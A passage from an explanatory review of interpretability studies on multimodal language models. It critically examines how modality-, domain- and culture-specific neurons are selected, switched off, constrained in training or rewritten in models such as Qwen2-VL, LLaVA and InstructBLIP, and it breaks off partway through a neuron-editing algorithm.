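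Fang and colleagues also scored neurons for their part in generating images. When GILL drew a dog, a segmentation model marked the dog in the picture, and a second tool estimated how much each component of the language model's final vector mattered to that region. Each neuron's score depended on how much it added to the important components. For a horse, the same neuron ranked first for both the word and the picture, but for a dog the top neurons differed. Across 1,000 images, the set of neurons for words and the set for pictures overlapped only partly, and they conclude that the crucial neurons are modality-specific. "Modality" here refers to what the model produces, so a neuron that helps GILL draw a dog may not fire when GILL is shown one.

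## Switching off or retraining the neurons of one modality

Switching a neuron off tests whether the model needs it, which can't be learned from when the neuron fires or which words it promotes. In *MINER*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) switched off modality-specific neurons in Qwen2-VL, which takes text, images and video, and in Qwen2-Audio, which takes text and sound. Setting these neurons to zero, 2% of all feed-forward neurons, lowered Qwen2-VL's average score from 0.56 to 0.24 and Qwen2-Audio's from 0.69 to 0.31. Switching off a random 2% had almost no effect.

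### How MINER selects neurons

The first of MINER's four stages splits the tokens of each prompt into text, image, video, audio and "special" tokens, which come from the model's input format and include markers between turns and placeholders for images. This split treats all processing at a text token as text processing. Huang and colleagues defend this by showing that most attention stays within each set of tokens. But the small amount that crosses to the text tokens carries the visual information needed for the answer, and they acknowledge that their method has trouble capturing it.

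The second stage gives each neuron five scores for each set of tokens:

- the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero
- its mean activation
- its maximum activation
- an average that gives more weight to tokens that receive more attention
- an average that gives more weight to tokens according to the attention they pay to others

A weighted sum combines the five. The third stage adds up the results over all samples, and the fourth selects the neurons with the highest totals, up to 2% of all neurons.

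No stage of MINER compares a neuron's score for one modality with its score for another. Suppose neuron A averages 5 on both image and text tokens, while neuron B averages 3 on image tokens and 0 on text tokens. When MINER scores neurons by mean activation, it ranks A above B for images, although only B's average differs between the two modalities. A can also be on the list for text. Huang and colleagues note that the lists can overlap, which leaves fewer than 2% of neurons in total. Their "modality-specific neurons" are therefore neurons that score high on one modality's tokens, regardless of their scores on the others.

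### How large the effect is

Huang and colleagues selected neurons on all 15 combinations of four datasets: TextVQA (questions about writing in photographs), COCO (captions), MMLU (text-only multiple-choice questions) and MSVD-QA (questions about short videos). The largest drop, to an average of 0.24, came from neurons selected on MMLU and MSVD-QA together. The average was 0.46 for neurons selected on all four datasets and 0.50 for those selected on COCO and MSVD-QA. This average combines three accuracies with three measures of caption quality, so a failure at captioning counts three times.

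The effect also depends on how many neurons are switched off. Huang and colleagues settled on 2% because switching off 1% had little effect and 5% nearly made the model collapse.

Random neurons are a weak control here too, since many of them may be nearly silent. One variant of the experiment partly addresses this by fixing activations at −0.1 instead of zero, which disturbs even a silent neuron. Doing this to random neurons still did no harm, while doing it to the selected ones did more damage than setting them to zero. The disturbances remain unequal because a neuron with an activation of 6 changes by 6.1, while a silent one changes by only 0.1.

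### How much depends on the score

Huang and colleagues also compared ten ways of weighting the five scores, each with four selection rules. The rules fix the number of neurons per layer, per modality, per both or not at all. They don't name the dataset, but the accuracy of about 0.90 under random removal matches the full model's score on TextVQA. Half of the comparison looks like this:

| Score | Fixed per layer and modality | Fixed per layer | Fixed per modality | No limits |
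|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Mean activation | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Maximum activation | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Half mean, half maximum | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Equal mix of all five | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Neurons with high firing rates are barely more important than random ones. This is a reason for caution about methods that rely on firing rates alone, although the entropy rule for image domains selects neurons with uneven rates rather than high ones.

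Of the 40 combinations, 37 left accuracy at 0.80 or above, and only one, a mixture of the mean and the maximum without limits on layer or modality, lowered it to 0.17. This is odd because, also without those limits, the mean alone left accuracy at 0.89 and the maximum alone at 0.85. Perhaps a few crucial neurons narrowly miss the cut-off on each separate list but pass it on the mixed one. If so, the drop depends on those few neurons and is little evidence about the thousands of others selected with them. Huang and colleagues don't state which weights they used for the headline results, and the equal mix of all five scores does almost no damage.

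*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) compares five rules for finding neurons tied to one emotion in speech, and finds that the choice of rule also affects how specific the damage is. In Qwen2.5-Omni, on one dataset, switching off the neurons chosen by one rule lowered accuracy by 9.0 points both on their own emotion and on the others. With another rule, accuracy fell by 12.9 points on the neurons' own emotion and by only 0.1 on the others. Switching off neurons chosen by the entropy of their firing rates lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, the same as switching off random neurons.

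### Whether the damage follows the modality

If MINER's neurons were specific to a modality, switching off those for video should spare text-only questions. The main experiments cannot test this, because they switch off the neurons selected for all modalities at once, including text. They do show how widely the damage spreads in Qwen2-VL:

| Neurons selected on | TextVQA | Caption similarity | MMLU | MSVD-QA |
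|---|---|---|---|---|
| (full model) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| TextVQA | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| COCO captions | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| MMLU | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| MSVD-QA | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

Switching off the neurons selected on video questions lowers the model's score by 37% on video questions and 36% on text-only ones. It also lowers the TextVQA score far more than switching off the neurons selected on TextVQA. Captioning gets much worse in three of the four cases, possibly because a caption is longer than a short answer and gives the damaged model more chances to make a mistake.

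In Qwen2-Audio, switching off the neurons selected on text-only questions lowered the speech transcription score the most, from 0.94 to 0.53. Switching off those selected on recorded speech lowered it only to 0.85. Every selection also reduced MMLU accuracy from 0.40 to 0.01 or less. Guessing among four options would give 0.25, so the model must have stopped producing usable answers, which is a general breakdown rather than the loss of one modality.

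Huang and colleagues switched off the text, special and image neurons separately, but only while the model captioned COCO images, and they report the results in a rescaled chart. Performance fell further as they switched off more of the three groups. The obvious next step would be to repeat this on MMLU. If the MMLU score stayed near 0.69 with only the image neurons switched off, that would give the label some support.

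*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) used a better design. It selected neurons on one part of the data and tested them on another, switching off equally large groups for related and unrelated tasks. In ten of twelve cases, switching off a task's own neurons hurt that task before switching off the same number hurt any unrelated task. These neurons respond to a concept in both sound and text. Recognition depended on them, not only on the neurons most specific to audio, so a task may not rely most on the most modality-specific neurons.

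### Five neurons that LLaVA cannot do without

A model can depend on a small group of neurons that have nothing to do with images. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, a 2026 workshop paper, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro searched LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP for small groups of neurons whose removal ruins the model. They ran each model on 300 images from each of ten object categories, always asking it to describe the object. They then ranked InstructBLIP's neurons by activation size multiplied by a gradient, and LLaVA's by activation size alone.

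They then switched units off in order of rank and tested the model on 100 new images per category. They counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity grew at least tenfold in one step while its CLIPScore was 22 or lower. Perplexity rises as the model assigns lower probability to a text, and CLIPScore measures how well the description matches the picture.

Removing five of LLaVA's 352,256 feed-forward neurons made the model collapse. The same five neurons, three in the second layer and two in the second-to-last, were responsible in all ten categories. For pictures of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to about 8,800. The collapse was sudden. On pictures of cars, removing the first four neurons made the descriptions worse but left perplexity stable, and removing the fifth caused the collapse.

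The four units mentioned in the study's abstract are outputs of the layer's final matrix rather than individual neurons. Each combines contributions from all 11,008 neurons in the layer.

InstructBLIP needed between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the category. It may be more robust, but the two ranking methods differ, so the choice of method could explain part of the gap. Ranking InstructBLIP's neurons by activation size alone would show whether it does.

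The collapsed models also failed on prompts without an image, so the five neurons in LLaVA are not visual neurons, even though Lu and colleagues found them by showing the model pictures. This is a problem for any experiment that picks "visual" neurons by how active they are. In LLaVA, 2% would be about 7,000 neurons, and if these five were among them, switching them all off would make the model collapse regardless of what the others did.

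Nobody has shown that Qwen2-VL contains such a group. The sudden drop to 0.17 would be consistent with one. So would the rise in the average from 0.25 to 0.50 when COCO was added to the video questions, since a slightly different ranking could leave a crucial neuron switched on. A simple check would be to repeat the MINER experiment while keeping the ten or twenty most active neurons switched on.

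When Lu and colleagues removed units from the vision encoder or the connector, the models still wrote fluent text, but it no longer matched the picture. In LLaVA, this took removing 17–30% of the units in the encoder or 61–97% of those in the connector. In InstructBLIP's Q-Former, removing 0.3–1.6% was enough. Perplexity rose at most about fivefold. If switching off visual neurons in the language model removed only vision, it should also produce fluent text that doesn't match the picture.

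### Deciding which neurons may change during training

Retraining can test whether a sorting of neurons is meaningful without breaking the model. Training a language model on images often makes it worse at text-only tasks. To try to prevent this, *NeuPAT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit for each neuron on how much training may change it. If the sorting is meaningful, limits based on it should work better than the same limits applied to random neurons.

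They started from Qwen3-4B, a text-only language model, and first trained only a connector between it and a vision encoder. They then ran 2,048 text prompts and 2,048 prompts with images through the model. A neuron's score on each set is its typical activation size multiplied by the length of its output row, so it reflects how much the neuron adds to the residual stream. In each layer, they took the smallest group of neurons that together made up 80% of the total score for text, and did the same for prompts with images. The two groups define four roles:

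| Role | In the text group | In the image group | Share of neurons | Treatment in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | yes | no | about 20% | frozen |
| Visual | no | yes | about 20% | free to change |
| Shared | yes | yes | about 45% | penalty for changing |
| Reserve | no | no | about 15% | free to change |

The penalty on shared neurons grows with how far their input weights move and the angle through which their output row turns. The image prompts also contain text, and the score counts every token, so "visual" here means important on prompts with images rather than active only on image tokens.

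Jin and colleagues sorted the language model's neurons before the model was trained on images. About a fifth of the neurons already mattered more for prompts with images than for text. As in InstructBLIP, neurons can respond to images this way without any change to their weights.

After training, the model took 11 language tests and five tests with images:

| Treatment of the neurons | Language average | Image average |
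|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 48.99 | – |
| All free to change | 43.92 | 60.98 |
| All frozen | 49.48 | 58.61 |
| All under the penalty | 47.85 | 59.77 |
| Four roles at random | 46.84 | 59.92 |
| Four roles by score | 49.06 | 61.05 |

Sorting neurons by score kept the model's language ability without lowering its performance on images. The random version, which has the same number of neurons in each role, recovered 2.9 of the 5.1 language points that the full method recovered, so more than half of the language benefit comes from limiting change in that many neurons, no matter which ones. The choice of neurons accounts for the other 2.2 points, and for 1.1 points on images.

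Even this remainder is a little uncertain. Two of the 11 language tests, bAbI and DROP, account for about 60% of the 2.2 points, and bAbI scores ranged from about 6 to 16 across similar versions of the method. Jin and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random assignments. With five other language models, the method raised the language average by 2.6 to 5.2 points over ordinary training, but they report the random comparison only for Qwen3-4B.

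Changing the treatment of one group of neurons at a time gives more specific evidence. When the language neurons were free to change, the language average fell by 1.95 points and the image average by 0.13. When the visual neurons were frozen, the image average fell by 1.46 points and the language average by 0.68. Freezing the shared neurons, a group more than twice as large, lowered the image average by only 1.04 points. So the visual neurons seem particularly useful for learning about images, though a comparison with freezing a random group of the same size would make this more convincing.

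The result with all neurons frozen limits what these results can show about how the model handles images. The frozen model's language score differs from the original model's, so other parts, presumably the attention layers, must have changed in training. With every feed-forward neuron fixed, the model still came within 2.4 points of the best image score in the table, so most of what it learned about images didn't require those neurons to change. Jin and colleagues call the neurons' roles "response-based functional approximations rather than causal explanations".

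### Removing attention heads instead

Since so much can happen outside the feed-forward layers, it helps to compare a coarser intervention, the removal of whole attention heads. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, ranked the heads of PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language assistant, by how much attention they pay to image tokens, and suppressed the top ones. Another model judged the results:

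| Heads suppressed | Captions judged correct | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

Captions got worse, and the model relied more on generic descriptions. Overall answer accuracy did not fall, although Shanbhag and colleagues saw more answers that sounded plausible but didn't fit the picture. Most of their experiments used 100 to 200 samples. At that size, the four-point rise could easily be chance, but the 17-point fall in caption quality is less likely to be.

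This looks more like a loss of vision than MINER's results do, because the model still answers questions and writes generic captions. However, Shanbhag and colleagues report no comparison with random heads and no test on text-only questions, so the damage could be general. Their selection rule has an advantage over ranking neurons by activation, because attention to image tokens is obviously connected to images.

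They also found that the last token's attention to image tokens peaks in the second-to-last of the model's 18 layers. They conclude that the model first processes the text and retrieves visual information late. As further support, they copied the states of image tokens from early layers into the last three layers, which hardly changed the output, whereas doing the same with text tokens ruined it. This comparison is uneven because the model's answer is computed from a text token, so overwriting text tokens destroys the answer directly. Image tokens can affect the output only through the attention that remains in those last layers, and by then much of their information may already have moved to other tokens.

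### Why the methods find neurons in different layers

Huang and colleagues found most of their modality-specific neurons in the shallow layers and a few in the final ones, and concluded that the modalities converge early. Other methods gave different distributions across layers. The four-way sorting placed visual and text neurons in the early and middle layers and multimodal neurons in the late ones. The entropy rule for image domains found fewer neurons in the middle layers than on either side, and the contribution score picked out mainly late layers. These studies also used different models, but the methods would give different results even on a single model.

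Take four neurons:

- A, in layer 2, has an activation of about 8 on every token of every input.
- B, in layer 10, reaches 0.5 on image tokens of any kind and stays at 0 on text.
- C, in layer 4, fires on medical scans and on nothing else.
- D, in layer 30, fires only at the last token, just before the model writes "church", and pushes toward that word.

A ranking by mean or maximum activation selects A for every modality. The four-way sorting rescales each neuron to its own maximum, so B's small activations count as much as A's large ones, and it classifies B as visual and A as multimodal. The entropy rule selects C and excludes A and B because they fire equally often in all image domains. The contribution score for "church" selects D, which the four-way sorting might classify as unknown because D fires on too few tokens.

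Each rule therefore tends to select neurons from layers where the quantity it measures is large. In LLaVA, the five neurons that cause the collapse were chosen by activation size and lie near the two ends of the model, which resembles the MINER profile. Ranking neurons by their contribution to a word favours layers close to the output. Fu and colleagues found high contribution scores mostly in deep layers for questions with and without images, which suggests that the neurons' depth depends more on the score than on the modality.

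The selection method also affects how many neurons are found in each layer. Two of MINER's four selection rules take the same number of neurons from every layer, so those rules would give nearly equal totals across layers in any model. NeuPAT sorts neurons within each layer, which guarantees that every layer has sizeable text and image groups. Shared neurons are the largest group in most layers, but because of this sorting, that doesn't show where the model combines text and images.

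A fair comparison would apply all the selection rules to one model with the same prompts. Researchers could then switch off the selected neurons a few layers at a time and measure how much worse the model answers questions with and without images. As a control, they could separately switch off equally active neurons from the same layers. The model would depend on the selected neurons for vision in the layers where switching them off does more damage than the control, and only on questions with images.

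## Switching off the neurons of one image domain

Huo and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP need the domain-specific neurons selected by the entropy rule. They set one domain's neurons to zero and asked the model questions from that domain, for example questions about satellite pictures with the satellite neurons off. They did this for each part of the model separately and then for all parts together. Of the 40 scores, 22 were higher than the full model's and 14 were lower.

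### Scores without a domain's own neurons

| Model and neurons off | Satellite | Driving | Medical | Everyday | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, none | 42.5 | 20.6 | 34.4 | 74.9 | 59.2 |
| Vision encoder | 42.1 | 24.6 | 34.3 | 75.8 | 58.3 |
| Connector | 42.5 | 24.2 | 34.4 | 74.9 | 59.2 |
| Language model | 41.0 | 24.2 | 34.5 | 75.7 | 59.0 |
| All three parts | 38.5 | 24.2 | 34.5 | 73.5 | 57.0 |
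| InstructBLIP, none | 34.7 | 20.6 | 28.1 | 66.1 | 24.0 |
| Vision encoder | 34.8 | 21.8 | 31.0 | 66.9 | 23.8 |
| Connector (Q-Former) | 33.1 | 20.0 | 32.4 | 67.1 | 24.6 |
| Language model | 35.5 | 24.2 | 32.6 | 67.1 | 24.4 |
| All three parts | 33.6 | 18.0 | 30.9 | 68.6 | 23.8 |

The satellite, medical and everyday scores are percentages of correct answers. An automatic judge rates the driving answers, and the document score depends on how closely the spelling of each answer matches that of the correct one.

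Switching off neurons in all three parts of the model lowers LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy most on satellite images, by 4.0 points. The document score falls by 2.2 points. The satellite test also switches off the most neurons, 2,605 compared with 843 for documents, which may partly explain the larger loss.

The medical scores could hardly have fallen. InstructBLIP starts at 28.1% on PMC-VQA, where guessing among the four answer options would give 25%.

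LLaVA-NeXT's improvement on driving, from 20.6 to 24.2, seems more likely to come from an error in the starting score than from switching off the neurons. Switching off the 13 driving neurons in the connector gives exactly 24.2, yet in the other four domains switching off the connector's neurons changes nothing. The score is also 24.2 with the language model's neurons off and with all three groups off. If the full model's true score were about 24.2, switching off the driving neurons would have almost no effect. The printed 20.6 matches InstructBLIP's starting score, so it may be a copying mistake. Huo and colleagues mention that removing domain-specific information sometimes seems to help, and leave the question for future work.

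InstructBLIP's fall on driving, from 20.6 to 18.0, is also weak evidence. All the driving scores in the table are multiples of 0.2, which would fit a test of 500 questions. On a test of that size, the fall would mean 13 fewer correct answers, and a single score near 20% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. The language model has more driving neurons than any other part of InstructBLIP, yet switching off only those neurons raised the score to 24.2.

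### The "10%" in the abstract

In the abstract of *MMNeuron*, Huo and colleagues report a "10% change of accuracy at most". The largest change in the table is 4.5 percentage points, InstructBLIP's gain on medical questions. They may mean the change relative to the original score, since LLaVA-NeXT's fall of 4.0 points from 42.5 is a loss of 9.4%. But by that measure, InstructBLIP's changes exceed 10%, with a loss of 12.6% on driving and a gain of 16% on medical questions.

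The appendix reports the same test on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. With neurons off in all three parts, satellite accuracy again falls by 4.0 points, from 54.2 to 50.2. The other results differ from those of the first test. The driving score falls from 37.2 to 33.5 instead of rising, medical accuracy falls from 34.8 to 31.8, and the document score rises slightly, from 74.7 to 75.0. Of the larger effects, only the satellite loss appears in both model sizes.

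In the larger model, switching off only the language model's satellite neurons lowers satellite accuracy to 48.3%. Oddly, accuracy is higher, at 50.2%, when the satellite neurons in the encoder and the connector are switched off too. The test may have been very small, since this model's satellite, medical and everyday scores all fit a set of 201 questions, where 109 correct answers make 54.2% and 97 make 48.3%. The gap between 48.3% and 50.2% would then be four answers.

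### How far the last layer moves

Because accuracy changed so little, Huo and colleagues also measured how much the neurons affect the model internally. They compared the hidden states at the last layer, which the model turns into word scores, before and after switching the neurons off:

d = ‖Hₙ − H_d‖ / ‖Hₙ‖

Here Hₙ is the normal hidden state, H_d is the hidden state with neurons off, and the bars denote vector length. A d of 50% means the hidden state has moved by half its own length. For comparison, they switched off the same number of random neurons across all parts of the model.

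| Model and neurons off | Satellite | Driving | Medical | Everyday | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, vision encoder | 49.90% | 35.74% | 30.98% | 17.19% | 46.75% |
| Connector | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Language model | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| All three parts | 49.90% | 35.74% | 30.98% | 17.19% | 46.75% |
| Random neurons | 32.76% | 16.04% | 18.90% | 8.41% | 21.81% |
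| InstructBLIP, vision encoder | 23.76% | 5.33% | 17.93% | 2.44% | 26.11% |
| Connector (Q-Former) | 6.52% | 6.95% | 11.61% | 2.93% | 14.58% |
| Language model | 11.98% | 9.62% | 12.13% | 6.84% | 7.80% |
| All three parts | 26.58% | 12.77% | 24.84% | 8.00% | 29.04% |
| Random neurons | 9.91% | 8.57% | 8.15% | 5.13% | 14.85% |

Switching off the domain-specific neurons in all three parts of the model changes the hidden state 1.5 to 3 times as much as switching off random neurons. In LLaVA-NeXT, nearly all of this effect comes from the vision encoder.

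A large d doesn't always mean that the answer changes, because d measures only how far the state moves, not in which direction. In the earlier toy model, the scores for "cat" and "tree" are twice the two components of the state, so (3, 1) gives 6 and 2. Moving the state to (4.5, 1.5) gives a d of 50%, and "cat" still scores higher, at 9 to 3. If the state moves to (1.9, 2.1) instead, d is 49%, but "tree" now scores higher, at 4.2 to 3.8.

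The two tables are hard to reconcile for LLaVA-NeXT. On satellite pictures, switching off the encoder's neurons alone changes the hidden state by 49.90%, and so does switching off those in all three parts, yet accuracy is 42.1% in the first case and 38.5% in the second. Switching off the language model's neurons alone changes the hidden state by 0.02% and lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. A change that small should alter an answer only when two options are almost tied.

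The measurement may understate the effect on the answer. Huo and colleagues don't specify which tokens they compared. If they used all of them, and a prompt has 2,000 tokens with hidden states of similar magnitude, a change confined to the last token would appear about 45 times smaller (√2,000 ≈ 45). A d of 0.02% could then correspond to a change of up to 0.9% at the token where the answer begins. That is still small, so differences between runs may explain part of the accuracy gap.

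### Underused information or quiet neurons

Huo and colleagues conclude that neither model makes full use of domain-specific information. They reason that switching off the neurons changes the hidden states considerably but barely affects accuracy, so the information must be present but contribute little to the answers. They describe the language models' representations as "highly generalized".

Huo and colleagues switched off 2,120 satellite neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's language model, and the last layer hardly changed. The simpler explanation may be that these neurons provide almost no information for the model to neglect. Setting a neuron to zero changes little if its output was already near zero, so this result is what one would expect if most of these neurons seldom fire, or fire very weakly, on satellite pictures.

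The entropy rule can easily select neurons that are rarely active, because these can also have low entropy. *Language Arithmetics* discards rarely active neurons before ranking the rest, but *MMNeuron* doesn't describe such a step.

This explanation doesn't work for InstructBLIP. Its language model is also a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, but switching off 1,419 satellite neurons changes the last layer by 12%, several hundred times as much as in LLaVA-NeXT, so these neurons are clearly active. Yet switching off the domain-specific neurons in the language model raises InstructBLIP's scores in all five domains. The claim that the model doesn't benefit from these neurons therefore has better support here. It doesn't follow that they contain useful information the model fails to use. Other neurons may provide the same information, or the selected ones may respond to features such as dark borders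 that don't help with the questions.

Publishing the selected neurons' firing rates and average activations would show whether they are rarely or only weakly active. To show that a model underuses information, researchers would also have to show that the information is present, for example by training a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from these neurons' activations.

### Random neurons and other domains

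Huo and colleagues used random neurons only for the hidden-state test, and neither the main paper nor the appendix gives the accuracy with random neurons off. It is therefore unclear whether LLaVA-NeXT's loss of accuracy on satellite pictures is larger than switching off random neurons would cause. Switching off random neurons changed its hidden state by 33% on these pictures, more than in any other domain, and might have lowered accuracy too.

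Results from a related model suggest that the loss from switching off random neurons would be small. In *From Heads to Neurons*, switching off a random 1% of LLaVA-1.5's feed-forward neurons lowered scores by 0.06% to 2.3% of their original value, depending on the task. LLaVA-NeXT's 9.4% loss is well above that range. But those tests used everyday photographs and didn't switch off neurons in the vision encoder, where LLaVA-NeXT's hidden states were most sensitive.

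Huo and colleagues also did not test how switching off one domain's neurons affects performance on another domain, so the satellite neurons could be generally useful ones that happen to fire more often on satellite pictures.

### Neurons tied to one culture

Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison for cultural groups instead of image domains. They studied Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Pangea 7B, which has broad multilingual training, and a version of LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral as its language model. Each of the 25 groups covers a country and language, or several pooled together, and the questions are about topics like local food, clothing and landmarks. They asked all questions in English to avoid selecting neurons for a language instead of a culture.

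They recorded which neurons fired on questions that the model answered correctly. For each group, they then chose 1% of the language model's feed-forward neurons by each of four rules:

- **Firing rate:** the neurons that fire most often on the group's questions.
- **Entropy:** the neurons with the most uneven firing across groups, after discarding rarely active ones. From this pool, they took those that fire most often for the group.
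- **Difference from the mean:** the neurons whose firing rate for the group is furthest from their average over all groups, in either direction.
- **Margin:** the neurons that fire most often for this group and have the largest gap to the group in second place.

Suppose neuron A fires on 30% of tokens in questions about Japan, 28% in questions about South Korea and 5% in questions about each of the other 23 groups. Neuron B fires on 12% for Japan and 4% for every other group. A's rate for Japan is 23 points above its average across all 25 groups, and B's is 8 points above, so the difference rule ranks A higher. The margin rule ranks B higher, because B's rate for Japan is 8 points above its second-highest rate and A's is only 2 points above. Switching off a neuron like A would probably affect answers about South Korea too.

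Zhao and colleagues tested each set of neurons on new questions about its own group and about the other groups. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Model and questions | Firing rate | Entropy | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, own group | +0.96 | +0.56 | −4.64 | −5.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, other groups | +1.07 | +0.61 | −1.31 | −0.64 |
| Pangea, own group | +1.00 | −0.74 | −4.20 | −4.33 |
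| Pangea, other groups | +0.89 | −0.37 | −1.34 | −0.72 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, own group | −2.50 | −4.43 | −1.46 | −1.39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, other groups | −2.74 | −4.44 | −0.53 | −0.63 |

In Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, the margin rule finds neurons that matter mainly for their own group. Its effect is much smaller in LLaVA-NeXT. With about 5,200 test questions and roughly a tenth of the answers changing, chance could move these averages by about half a point, so the gap between −1.39 and −0.63 is not convincing.

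LLaVA-NeXT's result with the entropy rule is the most relevant to *MMNeuron*. Switching off a group's own neurons lowers accuracy by 4.43 points, and switching off another group's neurons lowers it by 4.44. A test on only the matching questions would show a substantial loss and might lead someone to conclude that these neurons are specific to a culture. The loss of 4.0 points on satellite pictures in *MMNeuron* comes from that kind of test. The satellite neurons may still be specific, because the two selections differ in their details and Zhao and colleagues left the vision encoder alone. The entropy rule also sometimes selects neurons with more specific effects. In one test of emotional speech in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, an audio model lost 6.1 points on the emotion whose neurons were switched off and 0.8 on the others.

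The entropy result in LLaVA-NeXT probably comes from the last step of the selection, which takes the most frequently firing neurons in the pool. This favours neurons that fire often for many groups, so the sets for different cultures may largely overlap. The firing-rate rule has the same weakness, and switching off the neurons it selects has just as similar effects on the group they were selected for and on other groups. Huang and colleagues had also found firing rate a poor guide to a neuron's importance in Qwen2-VL.

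Zhao and colleagues also counted how many answers changed, whether or not they had been correct. In Qwen2.5-VL, switching off the most frequently firing neurons changed 17% of the answers, but accuracy rose by only one point because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A nearly constant accuracy, as in most of the *MMNeuron* tests, can therefore hide a considerable effect on the model's behaviour.

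The random control is a single set of neurons used for every group. Switching it off changed accuracy by −0.19 points in Qwen2.5-VL and −0.50 in LLaVA-NeXT. The neurons chosen for other cultures are a better comparison because they passed the same selection rule, but they aren't matched for activation. Neurons chosen for Japan fire more often on questions about Japan than neurons chosen for Kenya do, so switching them off disturbs the model more on those questions. Switching off neurons that are equally active on questions about Japan but don't distinguish between cultures would show whether the effect comes from cultural specificity or from activity alone.

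The effect also varies widely between the groups included in the averages. When Zhao and colleagues applied the margin rule to seven Spanish-speaking countries separately, switching off a country's own neurons lowered accuracy by 6.8 points for Mexico and by almost nothing for some others. For the Marathi-speaking part of the Indian data, accuracy rose by 4.0 points, a gain of only four correct answers on 101 questions.

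### Everyday visual units and medical questions

*NeuronEye* strengthens visual information instead of removing it. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the image tokens of Qwen2.5-VL 7B at layer 8, using everyday photographs from VQAv2, and groups the resulting units into 64 clusters by concept, such as people or clothing. For each question, a small network picks five relevant clusters and finds the patches where they are most active. *NeuronEye* then adds the clusters' content back into the image tokens for those patches. At layer 20, it also weakens the two directions along which the image tokens vary most.

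This raised accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial understanding, from 78.5% to 81.6%. The drop in medical accuracy, from 65.30% to 63.10% on OmniMedVQA-Mini, varied with the type of question:

| Type of question | Qwen2.5-VL | With NeuronEye |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 48.52% | 48.10% |
| Disease diagnosis | 63.74% | 60.94% |
| Severity of lesions | 57.61% | 55.43% |
| Type of scan | 97.57% | 96.18% |
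| Other biological attributes | 71.72% | 66.21% |

The researchers suggest that the units may not cover medical concepts. This is plausible, because the method can strengthen only what its units represent, and a question about a tumour might lead it to emphasise an irrelevant everyday concept. The small loss on anatomy fits this explanation less well, because organs are just as absent from everyday photographs as diseases are.

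The fall could also come from the small added networks, which the researchers trained on everyday questions. When they trained these networks without the sparse units, CV-Bench accuracy fell from 78.5% to 76.5%, about as much as medical accuracy fell with the full method. They don't report the same test on medical questions, or how much medical accuracy varies between training runs. Most importantly, they didn't train a version on medical images. If units learned from those images raised medical accuracy while the everyday units lowered it, there would be much stronger evidence that missing medical concepts cause the fall.

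Even that result would concern units of a separate network, so it wouldn't show whether Qwen2.5-VL itself has feed-forward neurons that it needs for medical images but not for other images.

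## Rewriting neuron weights to change what a description names

Switching a neuron off can only remove something from a model's answer. Researchers can also rewrite the neuron's output weights so that it makes a different word more likely whenever it fires. If they did this to the "cat" neurons and the model then called every cat a monkey but described everything else as before, that would suggest the model uses these neurons to name cats.

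Pan and colleagues rewrote the weights of the neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP with the highest contribution scores, meaning those that directly add the most to a word's logit. In their examples, the descriptions usually changed as intended. But the formula behind the edit suggests it could also have worked on many other neurons, as long as they were active at the right moment.

### Noise in the output weights

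The edit developed from the noise test on LLaVA's caption of a tree against a blue sky. Disturbing the top five neurons for "branches" produced gibberish, and Pan and colleagues repeated the test for the other three nouns. With the "tree" neurons disturbed, the model repeated a phrase about "Hamon's Garden". With the "leaves" neurons disturbed, it still described a tree with branches but also mentioned Homosassa, Florida. Disturbing the "sky" neurons came closest to removing a single concept, as the caption was fluent and no longer mentioned the sky, although the tree had become "possibly a palm tree".

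The random control in this test was weak because noise in a nearly inactive neuron has little effect. The size of the noise is another problem. LLaVA's 40-layer language model uses vectors of 5,120 components. If the original output weights are around 0.02, a typical size for such models, a neuron's output row has a length of about 1.4. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per weight, which gives it a length of about 36 (0.5 × √5,120), 25 times that of the original row. At an activation of 6, switching the neuron off would remove a vector of length 9 from the residual stream, while the noise adds a random vector of length 215. A disturbance this large would probably produce gibberish, whatever the neuron normally does.

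The noise also stays in the weights while the model writes the whole caption, so it enters the residual stream at every token where the neuron fires. Each wrong word then becomes part of the input for the next word. A neuron that fires at most tokens will therefore damage the caption far more than one that fires only before "sky".

Some of the top-scoring neurons are probably of this general kind. Neuron 212 in LLaVA's last layer, the punctuation neuron that ranks high for several unrelated nouns, is also the most active neuron when the model writes "church". If the top five neurons for "tree" and "branches" included one like this and the top five for "sky" did not, that alone could explain why only some of the captions became incoherent.

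### Turning a cat into a monkey

Pan and colleagues noticed that noise sometimes removed a noun from an otherwise fluent caption, so they replaced it with a calculated change. To turn "cat" into "monkey", their algorithm goes through the top neurons for "cat" one at a time:

1. It takes the neuron's activation o at the point where the model is about to write "cat".
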